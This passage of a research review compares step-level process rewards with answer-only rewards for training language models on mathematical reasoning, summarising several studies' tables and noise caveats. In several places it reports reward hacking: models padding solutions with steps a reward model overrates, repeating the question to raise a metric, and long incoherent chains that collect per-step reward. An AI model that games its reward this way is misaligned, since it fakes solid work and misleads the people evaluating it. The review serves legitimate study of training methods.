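$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

With α or β at 1, rewarding one measure generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its chain, so Yu and colleagues also scored the chains after removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. These rewards could separate two solutions with the same answer, but they favor chains that are clear and that the model uses, and such chains may still be wrong.

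Mang and colleagues rewarded validity more directly. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what any valid solution must establish. A 4-billion-parameter model used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10, and this score replaced the answer reward. The rubric scorer detected unsound solutions with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model told about the six kinds of flaw and 0.38 for an existing PRM.

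Mang and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and counted a problem as solved only if Gemini approved at least one solution with the right answer. The model trained on answer rewards solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained on rubric scores solved 62.6%. If a right answer alone had been enough, the figures would have been about 58% and 84%. Gemini's classification of the flaws showed fewer miracle steps in the rubric-trained model's solutions (50, against 175 for the other model) and fewer neglected conditions (113 against 232). It also showed more irrelevant errors (118 against 67), which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more room for small slips.

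The human annotators' counts suggest a smaller change in the reasoning behind right answers. Among solutions with right answers, they accepted 251 and rejected 152 from the model trained on answer rewards, and accepted 304 and rejected 153 from the one trained on rubric scores. The unsound share therefore fell only from 38% to 33%. Rubric rewards helped the model solve more problems soundly but did not reduce the number of right answers with unsound reasoning, though some of the remaining flaws may have been milder. Part of the gain may also come from Gemini's mathematical ability, which the rubrics passed on to a much smaller model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, but considered a comparison with direct scoring by Gemini too expensive to run.

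## Comparisons of step-level and answer-level signals

Although many right answers rest on unsound reasoning, scoring the steps doesn't necessarily train a better model, because step scores can be wrong and a model can learn to exploit them. Deciding between step scores and answer checks requires experiments that change only the training signal, and few papers include them.

### What a fair test holds fixed

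Ideally, the step-level and answer-level models train on the same problems and sampled solutions, with the same loss and compute. The number of pairs should match too, because only step scores can produce pairs from saturated questions. The training method can also change the result, as Kim and colleagues saw when they compared DPO with KTO. Papers that introduce a method often change the signal and the loss together, so PCPO needed a separate test with the same loss for both signals.

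The scorer's knowledge is harder to control. An answer check adds only the reference answer, while a PRM trained on a much larger model's judgements also passes on some of that model's mathematical skill. If the PRM gives better results, the cause may be that added skill rather than the step-level scoring. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by taking step labels and whole-solution labels from the same large PRM, but they used the labels to train scorers, not models that solve problems.

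Scores on small tests are very noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the 2024 AIME (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems). They recommend averaging at least ten runs. When they retested 1.5-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on the AIME were within the starting model's normal variation between runs. Larger test sets are still noisy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one base model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

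Training runs vary by chance, and repeating the evaluation doesn't remove that variation, so *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) counts each training run as one observation, however many questions the test has. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. Their accuracy differed by more than any change of data or recipe had produced, which overturned five conclusions already in the draft. The language of the reasoning chains was the same in all three runs, and their average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Measures of the reasoning may therefore need fewer runs than accuracy does, although language and length are much simpler properties than soundness.

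The comparisons below mostly give one score per condition, without error bars, so gaps of a point or two mean little on their own.

### Pairs chosen by answer labels or by step scores

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fair test on preference pairs in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They had a model write eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set, selected pairs in four ways, and trained on each set of pairs with one round of plain DPO. Each score is an average over four mathematics tests, with one answer per question.

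| How they chose the pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 56.7% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| Random right solution over random wrong one | 63.0% | 53.7% | 25.7% |
| Highest outcome reward model score over lowest | 62.2% | 54.1% | 25.4% |
| Highest PRM score over lowest | 62.8% | 53.9% | 26.4% |
| PRM, with high-scoring wrong solutions also rejected | 64.0% | 53.9% | 26.5% |

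The choice of signal made little difference here. The best PRM-based set beat answer labels by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8 points, but each average has a standard error of about one point from the limited number of test questions alone. On the larger Qwen model, DPO with answer labels gained 6.3 points, so nearly all the benefit came without step scores.

The last row combines both signals. Tu and colleagues ranked the solutions by their lowest step score and paired wrong solutions near the top with the highest-scoring right ones. They did this to stop the model from learning whatever had led the PRM to score wrong solutions highly. The plain PRM method does not use final answers, so it can rank a wrong solution above a right one. It can also form pairs on saturated questions, so the number of pairs probably differed between rows.

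Tu and colleagues also trained their PRM on data poorly suited to telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. DeepSeek-V3 labeled the steps, and they kept only the solutions for which the step labels and the answer agreed. This removed every solution with a right answer and a faulty step, which is the problem step scores are supposed to solve. A PRM trained on those cases might do better. The experiment measured only final answers, so it can't show whether any of the sets made the reasoning sounder.

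In a longer run, the PRM was retrained on fresh solutions after each round. The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 62.7%, 64.0% and 65.8% over three rounds. There was no three-round run with answer labels on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the PRM.

Hiss and colleagues found a larger effect when a judge picked the pairs on hard problems. Because the judge ranked whole solutions, this result supports using a finer signal than the final answer, but not scoring steps specifically.

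### Pairs checked by a logic solver

A scorer makes fewer mistakes if a machine can check the reasoning. In Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, models translate a problem into formal statements and give them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. If φ_C stands for the facts of the problem and φ_c for a claim, the claim follows when

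$$\text{SAT}(\phi_C)=\text{true}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{SAT}(\phi_C\wedge\neg\phi_c)=\text{false}.$$

For the clips problem, a model could write four statements: April is 48, May is half of April, the total is their sum, and the total is not 72. Z3 finds no way to satisfy all four, which proves that the total is 72.

Ganguly and colleagues sampled attempts from a larger model and sorted them into three grades. "Gold" attempts reach the right answer and include a formal program that runs, uses the problem's content and isn't trivial. "Silver" attempts reach the right answer with weak formal support. Most of the rest are "rejected". The researchers first trained models to imitate gold attempts, then used DPO to train them to prefer gold attempts over silver or rejected ones. Both attempts in a gold-silver pair reach the right answer, so they are ranked by their reasoning.

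For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 37 benchmarks rose from 85.6% to 96.0% with imitation and 97.0% with DPO. DPO improved solver support more than accuracy. Averaged by benchmark, it raised accuracy by 0.5 points and the share of attempts that were both correct and backed by the solver by 5.0 points. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern: solver-backed answers rose by 3.6 and 4.6 points, and accuracy rose by about half a point.

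To find out which parts of the method mattered, they trained variants of the 4-billion-parameter model and tested them on 1,000 harder questions, with four attempts at each:

| Training | Accuracy per attempt | All four attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| Imitating attempts with any real solver verdict | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| Imitating gold attempts | 58.5% | 40.9% |
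| More imitation, with the same compute as DPO | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| DPO, gold over silver or rejected | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| DPO, with the grades as three separate levels | 58.6% | 41.9% |

The variant in the first row was given no reasoning at all, so its much worse result is not a fair test of answer labels. A fairer baseline would imitate every full attempt that reached the right answer. The closest available test compares the second and third rows, where the extra checks on the formal program added only 0.2 points. DPO and further imitation also performed about the same at equal compute.

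The experiment provides little evidence about correct-correct pairs, because there were only 464 silver attempts, compared with 10,785 gold and 2,995 rejected. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test DPO without these pairs. Using silver as a separate level lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, which could be noise.

Z3 also checks only the statements it receives. A model could write that May is 36 and that the total is twice May, and Z3 would confirm that the total is 72. The check for use of the problem's content should catch some of these cases, but it works by matching pieces of text. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves the problem's meaning.

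### Mixing step and answer rewards

The largest reported advantage for step scores is in reinforcement learning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward, keeping the number of samples, the learning rate and the 580 training steps the same. The step reward is the share of a solution's steps that match calculations in the dataset's reference solution, with a penalty for very long chains. The mixed rewards are

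$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The study measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. On a subset of 45, it also measured how often the reasoning chains were logically well formed, using GPT-4o to help with the analysis.

| Weight λ on steps | Accuracy | Valid chains, of 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | |
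| 0.1 | 49.3% | |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone beat rewarding answers alone by 10 points. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the dip at λ = 0.1 occurs because the two rewards conflict, but they give only one score per condition, and a chance fluctuation of four or five points would also explain it. If it was chance, the dip gives a rough idea of the noise between runs, and the 10-point gap would still be too large to dismiss.

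However, the step reward came from full worked solutions, while the answer reward came from a single number. Matching the reference calculations in effect also teaches the model the reference solutions, which may explain part of the gain. It would have been useful to compare this with imitating those solutions for the same number of training steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter model also has much more to learn from grade-school solutions than a current model does.

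According to the abstract, step rewards produce more valid steps, but the model trained on steps alone had the lowest share of valid chains, about 10 of 45, against 18 for answer rewards. It wrote long chains with repeated or contradictory steps, which can earn reward for each matching calculation even when the steps don't fit together. With so few questions, the difference could still be chance. The mostly step-based mixture produced 60% valid chains, which is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that a small answer reward may help keep the chain coherent.

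A reward can also score the steps only when the answer is right. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 107-million-parameter model on generated puzzles with known correct chains. A right answer earned 1 if the chain matched and 0.2 if it didn't, and a wrong answer earned 0. This reward can rank solutions that reach the same right answer, so it can give GRPO a signal even when every answer is right. But the paper used it throughout to compare choices of training data, so the results don't show whether scoring the steps helped. In ordinary mathematics, requiring a match to one known chain would also penalise other valid derivations.

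### Filtering solutions instead of adding scores

A PRM can also influence training without giving any reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use it to decide which solutions the model learns from, in a method called PROF. The model writes more solutions than it needs, and PROF gives each one a consistency score

$$c=\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h-\lambda\,\mathbf 1[H=1\text{ or }H\ge H_\lambda]\Big)R,$$

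where r_h is the PRM's score for step h, H is the number of steps, and R is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The λ term penalises solutions that have only one step or too many. PROF ranks right and wrong solutions separately, keeps about equal numbers of each, and trains on them with ordinary answer rewards.

In the earlier example of ten right solutions and six wrong ones, keeping eight would mean keeping four of each. If four of the right solutions are unsound, a random choice of four keeps 1.6 unsound ones on average, while a perfect PRM would keep none. PROF stops rewarding the unsound solutions it drops but doesn't punish them.

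Ye and colleagues compared PROF with ordinary GRPO and with adding the average step score to the answer reward. They tested two versions of PROF: one filters only the correct solutions by step score and picks wrong ones at random, and the other filters both correct and wrong solutions by step score. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, with 16 samples per question.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
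|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with step scores added | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, filtering right solutions | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, filtering both | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Adding the PRM's step scores lowered accuracy for all three models. Solutions became much longer and the model's entropy fell towards zero, which Ye and colleagues interpret as the model learning to pad its solutions with steps that the PRM scored highly. They took the step-score weight of 0.8 from earlier work, and a smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less.

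Filtering right solutions helped every model, but some of the gains depend on the smallest tests. On the three larger tests, it raised scores by about 2.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for Llama, but lowered them by 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose entire gain came from the AIME. Filtering both right and wrong solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the larger tests by 1.9 points.

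The controls are better than in most of these papers. Random filtering did only slightly better than GRPO, so discarding solutions isn't enough by itself. PROF also stayed almost two points ahead when Ye and colleagues matched the total compute for sampling, scoring and training. With a weaker, 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the 7-billion-parameter model still reached 51.0%. Filtering only wrong solutions helped less than filtering only right ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing among correct solutions, which all have the same answer label.

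Another test used a method that trains only on correct solutions. When the method sampled eight solutions per problem and trained on all the correct ones, its average score was 37.8%. Using PROF to cut the eight solutions to four raised the average to 39.3%, even though this left fewer correct solutions to train on.

The evidence on soundness is weaker. In 2,000 samples from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with correct answers. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, compared with an expected 50% for a random half, so about 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of the GRPO model's test solutions with correct answers and 6% of the PROF model's. Even with 1,000 such solutions from each model, that difference would have a standard error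 of about 1.1 points.

If the 26% and the 8% came from similar questions, most of the improvement came from ordinary answer rewards, as the averaging argument predicts. Ye and colleagues also ran rollouts from the steps of correct solutions and found success rates 9% to 37% higher for PROF, depending on the test, though rollouts don't prove that the steps are valid.

### Giving each part of a solution its own reward

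PROF and the mixed rewards still give one score to a whole solution. They can rank solutions with the same answer, but they don't tell GRPO which step to blame. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, reward each part separately. They cut a solution at up to five points where the token-level entropy is high, which often coincide with words such as "however" that begin a new thought. A PRM scores each segment, and every token in segment i gets the advantage

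$$A=\frac{r_i-0.5}{0.289}+\big(R-\text{mean}(R)\big).$$

The values 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. R is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a length penalty. Whether the answer is right therefore shifts all of a solution's step scores up or down together.

Suppose six of eight solutions are right, so the mean of R is 0.5. In a right solution, a segment the PRM scores 0.9 gets 1.38 + 0.5 = 1.88, and one it scores 0.1 gets −1.38 + 0.5 = −0.88. Training would therefore discourage the false claim about half of 48 even in a solution that reaches the right answer, 72. In a wrong solution, a segment scored 0.9 gets 1.38 − 1.5 = −0.12, so a correct halving step would barely be penalized. If all eight solutions are right, the answer term is zero and the segment values depend only on the PRM scores.

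| Training | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, MATH | 7B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2% | 69.8% | 17.8% |
| Average step score added | 64.0% | 71.0% | 9.7% |
| Lowest step score (a method called PURE) | 64.2% | 71.4% | 18.9% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% | 23.7% |

PRPO solved 16 more of the 500 MATH problems than GRPO with one model and 11 more with the other. Its lead over adding the average reward was only two and five problems, respectively, so keeping the rewards separate contributed little there. The smaller model trained for two passes through the data with GRPO and eight with PRPO, which may account for some of its gain. The larger model trained for nine passes with GRPO and four with PRPO, so extra training can't explain its gain. Scoring the segments raised the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds, and Ding and colleagues didn't match the two methods' compute or measure whether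 the reasoning was sound.

Ding et al. and Ye et al. both found that adding average step scores lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the same PRM, Ding et al. saw accuracy fall from 17.8% to 9.7%, and Ye et al. saw it fall from 20.6% to 15.2%. The test has only 30 problems, so either drop could be partly due to chance, but the two teams worked independently.

Finer rewards can also do serious harm. When Ding and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on step rewards alone, its answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. They think that low scores early in a chain make the model less likely to continue to the better steps later on. The choice of where to cut the text into segments mattered even more. The smaller model scored 49.8% on MATH before training. After training, it scored 64.4% with cuts at high-entropy tokens, 29.8% with segments of equal length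 and 2.4% with random cuts. The drops probably occurred because a PRM scores text inaccurately when it breaks off in the middle of a step. A segment that mixes good and bad steps also gives both the same reward, but GRPO does this too and didn't collapse.

### Rewarding careful listening

Questions about audio recordings are a good test outside mathematics because they are often multiple-choice, which makes lucky guesses common. *AudioRSI* adds a reward for reasoning, assigned by a copy of the model called the critic. The critic is given the recording and compares each sampled solution with the others in its group. As in the ranking by Hiss and colleagues, a solution's score is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The critic compares whole solutions, not single steps. Its reward has the same weight as the answer reward, so a wrong solution that wins every comparison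 gets the same total reward as a right one that loses every comparison. Right solutions all get the same answer reward, so only the critic's reward separates lucky guesses from careful listening among them.

Training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with answer rewards alone gave 74.6% on the main test, MMAU. A fixed outside judge gave 75.1%, and a critic replaced by the improved model every 200 steps gave 76.1%. The gain from 74.6% to 76.1% is 15 questions in 1,000, and *AudioRSI* acknowledges that it comes from one training run per condition. The 200-step interval was the best of five tried on MMAU, and replacing the critic every 50 steps gave no gain over answer rewards. On three other tests, which were not used to choose the interval, the gains were 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points.

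The reasoning changed more than the accuracy did. Phrases that explicitly justify a claim appeared in 22% of chains, up from 3.5% with answer rewards, and GPT-4o Audio preferred the new chains in about three-quarters of comparisons. But counting these phrases measures only wording, and longer chains contain more of them. GPT-4o Audio scores only 62.5% on MMAU, so it is a weak judge of whether a chain describes the recording correctly. Three people agreed with the critic in all four cases they examined, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to measure soundness.

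### From reinforcement learning to pairs

Some of these results should apply to preference pairs more than others. At least with answer labels, DPO and reinforcement learning can give similar accuracy. After six rounds of DPO on correct-incorrect pairs, Tu and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.2% on five tests. Two versions that other teams trained using reinforcement learning with answer rewards averaged 48.8% and 47.7%. There is no equivalent comparison with step scores.

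The failures from adding step scores carry over least to DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new solutions and is trained toward those the PRM overrates. In a round of DPO, the PRM scores a fixed set of solutions before training begins, so the model can't raise its scores by padding solutions during that round. The risk returns over several rounds, because each new set of solutions comes from a model already trained on the PRM's rankings. DPO also uses only the order of the two solutions. An inflated score does no harm if the better solution still ranks first, but if the order reverses, DPO trains the model on the wrong preference at full strength.

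PROF's filter is the easiest to adapt for building preference pairs. The chosen solutions could be the correct ones with the best step scores, and the rejected solutions could be picked at random from the incorrect ones, as in the more cautious version of PROF. The gain from training only on filtered correct solutions suggests that this could help. Tu and colleagues found only small differences, which is a reason to expect little benefit, but their PRM had never been trained on solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, and PROF's PRM was probably better at identifying them.

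Plain DPO gives every token in a solution the same weight, so it has no counterpart to PRPO's separate rewards. Step-DPO and methods that weight steps or tokens are closer to PRPO. PRPO collapsed when the cuts were random, and these methods may also be vulnerable to badly placed cuts, since they depend on dividing a solution where one step ends and the next begins.
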